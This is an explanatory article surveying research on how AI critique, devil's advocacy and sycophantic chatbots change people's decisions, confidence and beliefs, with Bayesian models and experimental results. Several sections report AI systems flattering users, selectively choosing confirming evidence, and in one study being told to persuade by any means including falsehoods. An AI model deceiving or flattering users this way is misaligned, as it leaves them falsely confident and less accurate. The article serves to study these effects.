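# Effects of AI Critique on Human Decisions and Beliefs

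## What AI critique is and how its effects are measured

AI critique is output from an AI system that objects to, questions or argues against a person's judgment, plan or belief. People seek it when they ask a chatbot to find flaws in a business plan or to argue the other side of a political question. They also receive it without asking, as when diagnostic software disagrees with a doctor. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied whether AI critique improves decisions and makes beliefs more accurate, and the answer depends a good deal on what they measure.

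*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" as an example of the questions people now bring to chatbots. Suppose a woman who wants to leave a secure job for a small startup goes further and asks a chatbot to criticize her plan. It replies that her savings would last four months and that the startup depends on a single customer.

She may see a real gap in her plan, negotiate a later start date and choose better than she would have alone. She may also drop a sound plan because the objections were fluent. Or she may give the challenge little or no weight and keep her original view, which is discounting. She could even end up more eager to leave than if she had never asked. Researchers who run survey experiments on corrections call this backfire, a shift away from the evidence or argument presented, measured against a control group.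 Finally, she may skip the reasons and adopt the verdict, which is outsourced judgment.

A friend who learns only that she stayed in her job can't tell which of these happened, but the wording of her request gives a hint. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between asking an AI to decide and asking it for options or considerations. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, users asked the AI to make the choice in about 45% of the personal prompts about choosing an action. The AI's replies vary in the same way. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) lists possible answers to someone who hates their job, ranging from a question about what exactly they hate to a command that gives them nothing to weigh, "You must quit your job immediately."

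### Forms of critique

The woman told the chatbot which side to take, so its objection is assigned. It is playing devil's advocate, a person or system assigned to argue against a position whether or not the position is sound. Sincere disagreement from an AI system means only that nobody fixed its side in advance and its assessment still went against the user. Such disagreement is itself some evidence against the plan, and Bayesian models of learning make precise how the strength of that evidence depends on the system's record on similar questions. An assigned objection provides no evidence beyond the reasons it contains, so the woman would be mistaken to be alarmed merely because the chatbot objected.

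*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people playing devil's advocate struggled to argue points they did not believe and raised superficial objections. This is one reason for giving the role to an AI.

The reasons in a counterargument can target different parts of a plan. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), AI challengers label each attack with a term from argumentation theory. Suppose a woman plans to leave her job for a startup. A challenger undermines her argument by disputing a premise, such as how long her savings will last. It rebuts by arguing for the opposite conclusion, perhaps that she is likely to be promoted if she stays. It undercuts by accepting her facts but denying that they support her conclusion. For example, three of her friends did well at startups, but friends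 who failed may talk about it less. She can check the first kind of objection against her bank statement, but the other two take judgment.

AI critique can take the form of questions, which assert little or nothing. For example, a chatbot might ask a user what she would do if the startup folded in a year, and let her answer. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback came as questions than when it came as explanations. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes ArtBot, which asks users for their own reading of an artwork instead of showing them the curator's text. Users often paused to consider their own view before going on, which suggests that they were thinking but doesn't show whether their thinking improved.

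In a two-sided debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so the woman would read the case for leaving next to the case for staying. An error flag marks one item as probably wrong ("your budget leaves out health insurance") with little or no argument. Its value depends heavily on how often it marks correct items by mistake.

### What counts as a better decision or belief

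Decision quality means how good a choice is by a standard fixed in advance, such as a known correct answer, an expert rating or an outcome. These standards are hard to apply to the job case. It has no known correct answer, the outcome depends on luck as well as judgment, and the person deciding never learns how the other choice would have turned out. Most experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and accept that these only stand in for the decisions people care about.

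*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a different standard for political opinions, where no answer is simply correct. It compares AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue in small groups. If conversations with an AI move average opinion the way those polls did, that counts in the AI's favor. This is a standard for the process and does not establish which opinion is true. The authors warn that similar shifts may come about in quite different ways.

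Belief updating is a change in what a person believes, or in how confident they are, after new evidence or argument. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measures it in two ways, using a slider that runs from certainly false to certainly true. A belief switch occurs when a person crosses the midpoint. A belief shift is the distance a person moves toward the AI's position, and is negative if they move away. If the woman goes from 80% sure that she should leave to 60% sure, her belief has shifted 20 points toward the critique without switching, a change that a researcher would miss by recording only her final choice.

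Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Critique can improve calibration without changing any answers, by making people less confident in their wrong answers.

Another measure is reliance on the AI. Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Judging either requires knowing the person's first answer, the AI's position and the person's final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) limits its reliance measures to cases where the person and the AI disagree at first, since agreement doesn't clearly show that the person relied on the AI. On a question with two possible answers, there are four such cases, depending on whether the AI is right and whether the person switches to its answer.

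| First answer | AI's position | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal, through overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly held firm |

Two common ratios come from this table, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions from Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who end up right among those who started wrong and got correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who stay right among those who started right and got incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about ten reported either ratio.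 Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a person can tell good advice from bad or is just following a system that happens to be good.

### Changed minds, confidence and satisfaction

Counting how often people change their minds after an AI critique doesn't measure whether the critique improved their answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's answer, which by design was right about half the time. The students adopted the AI's answer in 79% of cases. Their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

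The set-up favored persuasion. For each student, the researchers picked a question the student felt especially unsure about, and they told the model to persuade by any means, including falsehoods. So the 79% figure is not an estimate of how often chatbots change minds in daily life. But the study shows that people can change their beliefs a great deal without becoming more accurate.

The students' calibration got much worse: on average, they began about 10 points overconfident and finished about 40 points overconfident. Zero on the confidence scale means a pure guess, which is right half the time on a two-option question. On the conversion that Jones and colleagues use for their chance baseline, 21% confidence means a 60% chance of being right, and 76% confidence means an 88% chance.

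Time spent thinking is also an unreliable proxy for accuracy. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), a voice assistant either confirmed or contradicted participants' self-diagnoses. Participants took an average of 6.0 seconds to give a final answer after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. Confidence moved about one point higher on a seven-point scale after confirmation than after contradiction. Neither measure shows which participants had the right diagnosis.

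Satisfaction ratings can also fail to track quality. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with a version instructed to put accuracy first and point out problems in the user's reasoning. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer, the critical version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time and the ordinary one 59.6%. People who discussed policy with the critical version rated it lower on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26), so a company that tuned its product on satisfaction ratings would have dropped the more accurate version. The instructions may have changed the chatbot's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so it's unclear which change people disliked. A separate group used the same chatbots for feedback on emails, and the quality of the finished emails did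 not differ detectably.

### The arithmetic of corrections and reversals

Critique can change accuracy in only two ways. A correction turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a harmful reversal does the opposite. Let *a* be the share of people who start with the right answer, *h* the share of those right answers that end up reversed, and *c* the share of wrong answers that end up corrected. Then:

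accuracy after = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is an accounting identity. It holds by definition and needs no theory of how people think.

The same critique can raise one group's accuracy and lower another's, depending on how many people were right to begin with. In a hypothetical case, critique corrects 40% of wrong answers and reverses 15% of right ones. If a group of 1,000 people starts at 60% accuracy, critique corrects 160 of the 400 wrong answers and reverses 90 of the 600 right ones, so accuracy rises to 67%. If the group starts at 90%, critique corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers and reverses 135 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls to 80.5%.

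Gains and losses cancel when (1 − *a*)*c* = *ah*, or at a starting accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *h*). Here that is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%. Groups that start below this level improve, while those that start above it get worse. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) makes the same point about language models that revise their answers. If they start at 90% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than nine times the reversal rate for revision to improve accuracy.

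The identity also accounts for the result in Jones and colleagues' experiment. Of the students who started wrong, 76% switched to the truth after the AI argued for it, and 82% of those who started right switched to a falsehood after the AI argued for that. With 51% of students right at the start, the identity gives about 46% right at the end, within rounding of the 47% observed.

Much of the published work on this formula concerns AI models that check their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state it in *Confidence v.s. Critique* and test the effect of harsher requests for revision. When the researchers simply asked the question again, a small Llama 3 model corrected 29% of its wrong answers and kept 91% of its right ones. When they told it to look for mistakes, it corrected 49% of its wrong answers but kept only 68% of its right ones. Calculated from these averages, the break-even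 point drops from about 76% to 60%. The model is old and people are not language models, but harsher critique may also raise both *c* and *h* in people.

More rounds of critique don't help the high scorers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if both rates stay constant over many rounds, accuracy converges on the break-even point wherever it started. In the invented example, a second round would raise the weaker group from 67% to about 70% and lower the stronger one from 80.5% to about 76%. Selective critique would help, because if critique never led anyone to abandon a right answer, *h* would be zero and the break-even point would be 100%. An error flag that appears only at real errors comes close to this, while a devil's advocate who objects to everything has no such protection.

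The example assumes that *c* and *h* are the same for both groups, but they may well differ between real groups. People who start at 90% may be better at defending right answers, or their few remaining errors may be harder to correct. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found differences among doctors looking for disease in the esophagus. When the AI's suggestion was correct, non-experts were more likely than experts to move from a wrong diagnosis to the right one, but experts were more likely to abandon a right diagnosis that the AI had just supported. The 73% comes from invented rates, so it shouldn't be applied to a real group without measuring both rates in that group.

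### What control groups and preregistration add

A general problem with before-and-after comparisons is that people who answer twice sometimes change their answer for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) covered 1,300 image assessments by clinicians, who corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's diagnosis. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so disagreement from the AI can't explain the change.

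A no-AI control group lets researchers separate the effect of the AI's critique from the effect of reconsidering. Its members reconsider their answers without AI for as long as the other participants do, and researchers subtract whatever change they show. If the woman in the opening case would have noticed the gap in her savings just by rereading her plan, researchers should not count that as an effect of the chatbot. The control group has to answer twice, because a group that answers only once can't show how much reconsidering changes people's answers.

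Even a good no-AI control can't isolate the effect of the critique. Talking to a chatbot takes attention and may be novel or flattering, and any of these could change an answer regardless of what the chatbot argued. In a neutral-AI control, participants still talk to a chatbot, but it gives no critique. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with an AI, three quarters about a policy topic and the rest about travel. Half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, so merely using one might have changed opinions. Opinions in the policy group moved in line with the earlier deliberative polls, but opinions in the travel group showed no such association, so chatbot use alone didn't produce the pattern.

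Opinions spread further apart after the policy conversations. This before-and-after change was statistically significant, but its difference from the change in the travel group was not (p = 0.07). Without the travel group as a control, the authors could also have reported a more alarming conclusion, that AI conversations polarize people.

A control group matters most when testing for backfire, because some people move away from any argument by chance. Wu and colleagues found that 19.3% of responses moved against the AI's position. The figure fell to 12.2% when they re-sorted the responses by what participants *thought* the AI's position was, because many who seemed to move against the AI had misread its message. The experiment lacked a group that saw no AI message, so the remaining 12.2% may reflect resistance or chance variation.

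Preregistration addresses a different weakness, researchers' freedom to choose which comparisons to emphasize after seeing the results. Researchers publish a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and analyses before they analyze the data. An experiment on critique can measure switches, shifts, confidence, satisfaction, decision times and accuracy, each for experts and novices separately. If 20 independent comparisons are made where no real effect exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test. A registered plan shows which comparison the researchers meant to make, and it makes failed predictions visible. Jones and colleagues had registered the prediction that an AI would persuade better when it argued for the truth, but their first experiment found no such advantage. Registration doesn't fix a weak design, such as a before-and-after study with no control group.

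## Models of learning from an AI that agrees or objects, and their tests

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. A person starts with odds on some claim and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, one below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does not change the belief.

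Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave participants a puzzle about two bags of marbles. The marbles in the Red Bag are 60% red, and those in the Blue Bag are 40% red. Someone picks a bag, with the Blue Bag twice as likely as the Red, and draws a red marble. The odds on the Red Bag start at 1 to 2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the new odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%. The Blue Bag is therefore still the better guess, even though the red marble is evidence for the Red Bag.

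### What an assigned objection is worth

If a woman asks a chatbot to argue against her plan to join a startup, it will object with probability 1 whether the plan is good or bad. Its objection therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the plan is bad. Praise from a chatbot that praises every plan also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

By contrast, suppose a sincere critic objects to 80% of bad plans and 30% of good ones. Its objection is about 2.7 times as likely if the plan is bad, so it should take someone from 50% sure that the plan is bad to 73%. Its approval should take her down to 22%. Now suppose a very agreeable chatbot objects to only 15% of bad plans and 5% of good ones. Its approval should lower her only from 50% to 47%, but its rare objections are three times as likely if the plan is bad, so they should count slightly more than the critic's. These calculations show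 how people ought to treat dissent. Experiments can test whether people actually respond differently to authentic and assigned dissent.

How much the content of an assigned objection should change a listener's mind depends on how the advocate found it. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with the two biases equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The problem is to work out how likely it is that the coin favors heads.

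If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the answer is 89%. If the speaker is reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails and the answer is 6%. A devil's advocate is more like a speaker who looks for three heads to report and leaves out the other flips. Ten flips contain at least three heads 99.7% of the time with the heads-favoring coin and 70% of the time with the other one, so the ratio is only about 1.4 and the answer is 59%.

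So an advocate's reasons are evidence to the extent that such reasons are harder to find against a sound plan than against a bad one. If a chatbot can produce three plausible objections to nearly any plan, she learns very little about her own plan from getting three. She can still use the claims she can check for herself, such as the claim that her savings would last four months.

*Biased information as anti-information*, a set of notes by the writer Gwern, points out that a person who becomes more confident after hearing a weak objection may be reasoning well. In a chat included in the notes, one participant works out an example. Arguments for a claim vary in quality, averaging 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. An advocate for the claim has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. All four are above both averages, but the likelihood ratio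 is 0.40, so hearing them should make the listener *less* inclined to believe the claim. If the claim were true, someone with ten arguments to choose from should have had better ones. If the advocate had only six to choose from, the same four arguments would support the claim, with a ratio of 1.29.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, and Yudkowsky warns against using it to dismiss every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. If the startup has only one customer, that is true whoever points it out. People who care about a question usually know their own side's best arguments already, so they have no reason to suppose that whoever selected a counterargument left out favorable evidence they haven't heard.

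### An AI that draws its examples from the user's own theory

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) uses the same framework to study the opposite problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Batista and Griffiths treat it as a fault in sampling, in which the AI picks examples that fit what the user already thinks and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world.

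Their model starts with a person who has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and assigns a probability to each possible hypothesis *h*. The person picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot ignores *h*\* and returns an example from the real process. As the person sees more of these examples and updates by Bayes' rule, the hypothesis that predicts them best becomes more probable. If the true hypothesis is among the candidates, its probability approaches 1.

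A sycophantic chatbot instead generates an example *d*₁ from *h*\* itself. The user, unaware of this, updates in the ordinary way. Batista and Griffiths then average the result over all the hypotheses the user might have named and all the examples the chatbot might have returned:

average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The user's average belief after the conversation equals their belief before it. Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability that the user assigned to seeing *d*₁, and a chatbot that samples from the user's own hypotheses produces *d*₁ with that same probability, so the two cancel in the average.

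In the two-bag example, someone who gives the Red Bag a 1/3 chance names it a third of the time, and the chatbot draws a marble from whichever bag she names. The marble is red with probability (1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 47%. A red marble raises her belief in the Red Bag to 43%, and a blue one lowers it to 25%. Weighted by how often each color occurs, her average belief is still 1/3. If the marbles came from the real bag instead, her average belief would move in the right direction, rising to 36% if that bag was Red and falling to 32% if it was Blue.

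Each individual user departs from the average, however, seeing example after example that fits and growing steadily surer. If the exchange goes on long enough, a third of users will end up certain of the Red Bag and two thirds certain of the Blue Bag, whichever bag is real. This result requires only that users mistakenly assume the chatbot's examples come from the world, not that they engage in wishful thinking or confirmation bias.

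### The rule-discovery experiment

To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people start with a narrower rule, such as "goes up by 2". The 557 participants, recruited online, each talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, so they saw only two new ones before their final guess.

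| What the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the participant's stated rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the participant's stated rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the default chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Users of the default chatbot, which had no instructions about which sequences to pick, did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. About 94% of the default chatbot's users finished with a wrong rule, and on average they were more confident than when they began. Under a fifth instruction, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically, again with no guidance on sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than the default, which suggests that the chatbot's choice of examples, rather than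 its praise, made participants less likely to find the rule.

The comparison closest to AI critique is the least conclusive. Participants whose chatbot was meant to disprove their rule found the true rule more often than those whose chatbot confirmed it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.143). The first group also did better than the default group, but the difference was only narrowly significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The evidence for a difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is much stronger (p < 0.001).

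Tailored disconfirmation may have done worse than random evidence, even though the AI knew the rule in both cases, because it can refute a stated belief without testing the assumptions around it. Batista and Griffiths did not test this explanation, but their example of a disconfirming sequence suggests it. To someone who guesses "goes up by 2", the AI might show 2-8-14. This refutes the guess, but the numbers still rise in equal steps, so the obvious repair is "even numbers that go up by the same amount", which is also wrong. A random sequence such as 40-6-18 would rule out all of these ideas at once. With two new sequences, participants had little time to work through the assumptions one by one. Asking a chatbot what is wrong with a plan may have the same limitation, compared with looking at a fair sample of how similar plans turned out.

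Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of participants in the random group and 1.8% in the confirming group. Random sequences are frustrating, and if the people who gave up were the least likely to solve the puzzle, the 29.5% discovery rate is too high, though probably not by much. Even if 16.1% of the random group were also missing from the count of discoveries and none of them would have found the rule, the rate would still be about 25%. The average fall in confidence is harder to trust, since nobody knows how the missing people would have rated themselves. Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude incomplete cases, but used a language model to recover partial answers because completion differed between groups.

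The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well. Most first guesses are narrower than the true rule, so every example that fits the guess also fits the rule, and testing such examples can never expose the error. A person whose guess was too broad, or just wrong, could learn from testing an example that fit the guess but not the rule.

### Users who know that the chatbot flatters

The people in Batista and Griffiths' model don't know about the biased sampling, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this remedy in simulation. The simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim and voices an opinion in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of data, each pointing toward the truth 60% of the time. With some fixed probability it answers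 sycophantically, choosing or inventing whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but with a completely sycophantic one it happened half the time to users who took its answers at face value. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still select which true statements to make.

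Informed users, who knew the chatbot's strategy and estimated its sycophancy as they went along, did much better. On average, they learned the truth from a mildly sycophantic chatbot and stayed undecided with an extremely sycophantic one. Some still became certain of something false, significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because the sycophancy became easy to detect. For informed users, a chatbot limited to true statements was more dangerous than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically than fabrication.

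These are simulations of ideal reasoners, with parameters the researchers chose for plausibility. They show that even a rational reasoner can become falsely certain, but not how often this happens to real people.

### An experiment with a no-chat control

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how slanted advice affects actual choices. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30 assembled by other economists. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, choosing how much money to share with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and solving the two-bag puzzle. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either went straight to the decision, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's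 GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and in each of the 30 tasks it agreed with and flattered participants on average. If people took what it said at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chat, the two groups' average choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth, with each group moving about the same distance. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, on how much to pay for coffee, showed divergence that was even marginally significant.

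The seven tasks with correct answers give better evidence of improvement than convergence does, because people with different tastes can reasonably invest different amounts. On those tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This modest gain also counts against the suspicion that the chats merely added noise and moved choices away from the ends of the scale.

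Most researchers did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10.0% expected convergence as large as the effect they were asked to predict. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have brought that worry to mind.

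The more sycophantic chatbot raised the supporting share to 77%, and the convergence disappeared. Choices ended up about as far apart as with no chat, so the extra slant affected participants but didn't drive their choices apart.

### How slanted advice can bring people together

To explain this, Conlon and Schwardmann offer a model in which users expect the AI to lean their way and allow for it. Suppose two people are estimating a quantity, and one starts at 60 and the other at 40. The AI has information of its own that points to 52, but it shades each answer by 5 toward the user's side, so one person hears 57 and the other hears 47. If both expect exactly that much shading, they undo it and recover 52. Giving this the same weight as their first guess, they finish at 56 and 46, and the gap has shrunk from 20 to 10. In general:

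change in gap = *w* × [2(β − β̄) − *D*]

Here *w* is the weight people give to the AI's information, β is the actual slant, β̄ is the slant they expect and *D* is the original gap. On this account, the amount of sycophancy doesn't matter as long as people expect it. Problems arise when the slant exceeds what they are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their more sycophantic chatbot this way.

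The formula also implies that convergence alone doesn't prove their explanation, because people can converge without correcting for slant. Users who expect no slant, and so take 57 and 47 at face value, finish at 58.5 and 43.5, so they also converge, but by less. Advice drives people apart only when the unexpected slant is more than half the original gap.

The main evidence for correction is that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than those who use it less (0.26 versus 0.10 standard deviations), presumably because they know what chatbots are like. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful. They may instead give the AI more weight (a larger *w*), which would produce the same pattern.

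Conlon and Schwardmann are on firmer ground in arguing that the chats conveyed information. Convergence was greater in conversations where the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more checkable facts. On tasks with correct answers, it was greater when the chatbot mentioned a number near the right one. They also looked for signs of other explanations:

- **Time to reflect.** Longer chats did not produce more convergence. However, nearly all chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so there was little variation to learn from, and no group spent the same time thinking alone.
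- **Questions from the AI.** Convergence was unrelated to how many questions the chatbot asked, which counts against the idea that it worked by drawing out people's own reasoning.
- **The novelty of counterarguments.** People may have already thought of the points in their favor, in which case each opposing point should count for more. In fact supporting and opposing points had similar effects in opposite directions, and supporting points counted for slightly more, if anything.
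- **Flattery that sweetens criticism.** Opposing points and facts were no more strongly associated with convergence when more support accompanied them.

All four tests are correlational, and a participant's own messages partly determine how a chatbot replies. The researchers tested another rival explanation more rigorously by assigning extra sycophancy at random. If obvious flattery made people suspicious of their first view, more of it should have increased convergence, but convergence fell.

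### Demand for more sycophantic models

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. A common fear is that competition will cause such a trend, which would soon make results from today's models out of date.

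Participants didn't want more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, a difference that was only marginally significant. These tiny effects suggest that people have about as much agreement as they want, which is compatible with Naveed and Fain's finding that users also dislike a chatbot that is more critical than usual. People asked for AI advice most on complex tasks and on those with a correct answer, not on the tasks where it did least to bring choices together.

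### Whether the two experiments conflict

Different comparisons explain most of the apparent conflict between the two experiments, one of which seems to show that ordinary chatbots entrench mistakes and the other that they correct them. Batista and Griffiths had no group without AI. Their default chatbot did worse than a source of unbiased examples, which doesn't show that people would have done better alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had a no-chat group but no impartial adviser. A typical chatbot could well be better than no advice and worse than fair evidence, which would produce both sets of results.

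The chatbots also differed in the information they could provide. In the number game, the AI contributed only a choice of examples, and examples that fit the player's guess add almost no information. In the economic tasks, 38% of the points the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user, and it could sometimes calculate the answer. The two models differ in the same way. Batista and Griffiths' sycophantic AI only produces examples from the user's theory, while Conlon and Schwardmann's always passes on its own information, somewhat slanted. Neither assumption holds for every conversation. A chatbot that helps with a tax estimate resembles the second model, and one that elaborates on a user's favorite theory may be closer to the first.

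The experiments come closer to agreeing about confidence. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became surer of their decisions after talking to either chatbot, and the more sycophantic one raised their certainty on subjective tasks more than the other did. It also widened the gap between opposite-leaning people's confidence in their own sides by 0.12 standard deviations, though their choices did not diverge. Batista and Griffiths' model predicts this kind of effect.

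Neither experiment can provide much evidence about rare outcomes or long conversations. Chandra and colleagues' informed users were sensible on average, but a minority still spiraled over 100 rounds. Three-minute chats about small stakes could likewise show a reassuring average effect even if a few people in every thousand would become certain of something false after weeks of talking to the same chatbot.

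## Experiments with human devil's advocates

In 1587 the Catholic Church created an official role for someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by calling the candidate's miracles fraudulent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church dropped the traditional position in 1983, but by then management researchers were testing the same idea on business plans. Their experiments, and later ones by psychologists, bear on whether listeners respond differently to assigned and sincere objections, which the Bayesian models leave open.

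### Structured conflict in planning groups

In devil's advocacy, some members of a planning group criticize the plan the others propose, without offering one of their own. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. A consensus group just talks until its members agree.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students analyze a company using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges then rated the groups' recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The first two methods beat consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

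In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared groups with their individual members to check whether groups did well only by deferring to their ablest member. Groups using either conflict method made better recommendations than their best member had made alone. Consensus groups did not do significantly better than even their average member.

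Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business game. Dialectical inquiry left their companies better placed for the long term, and participants liked it best, even over consensus. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favored devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry.

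Researchers agree more that having a devil's advocate is better than having no critic. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. However, much of this research used a comparison group that received an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. This is a weak comparison because someone who reads a plan and a critique has more information than someone who reads only the plan. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) also point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques impose a structure on the discussion. The structure may help even if the objections do not.

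### Sincere and role-played dissent

Nemeth had doubted for years that faked dissent could be useful. In her first experiment on the question, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in an injury case, and all of them initially favored less than $150,000. Each participant saw two other members agree with them and, in the groups with dissent, the third argue for a high award. Some participants thought this was the dissenter's own opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the messages, so the arguments were identical in both cases.

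Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. In general, those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held, which psychologists call bolstering. Bolstering differs from backfire because people can think up new defenses of a view without moving further toward it.

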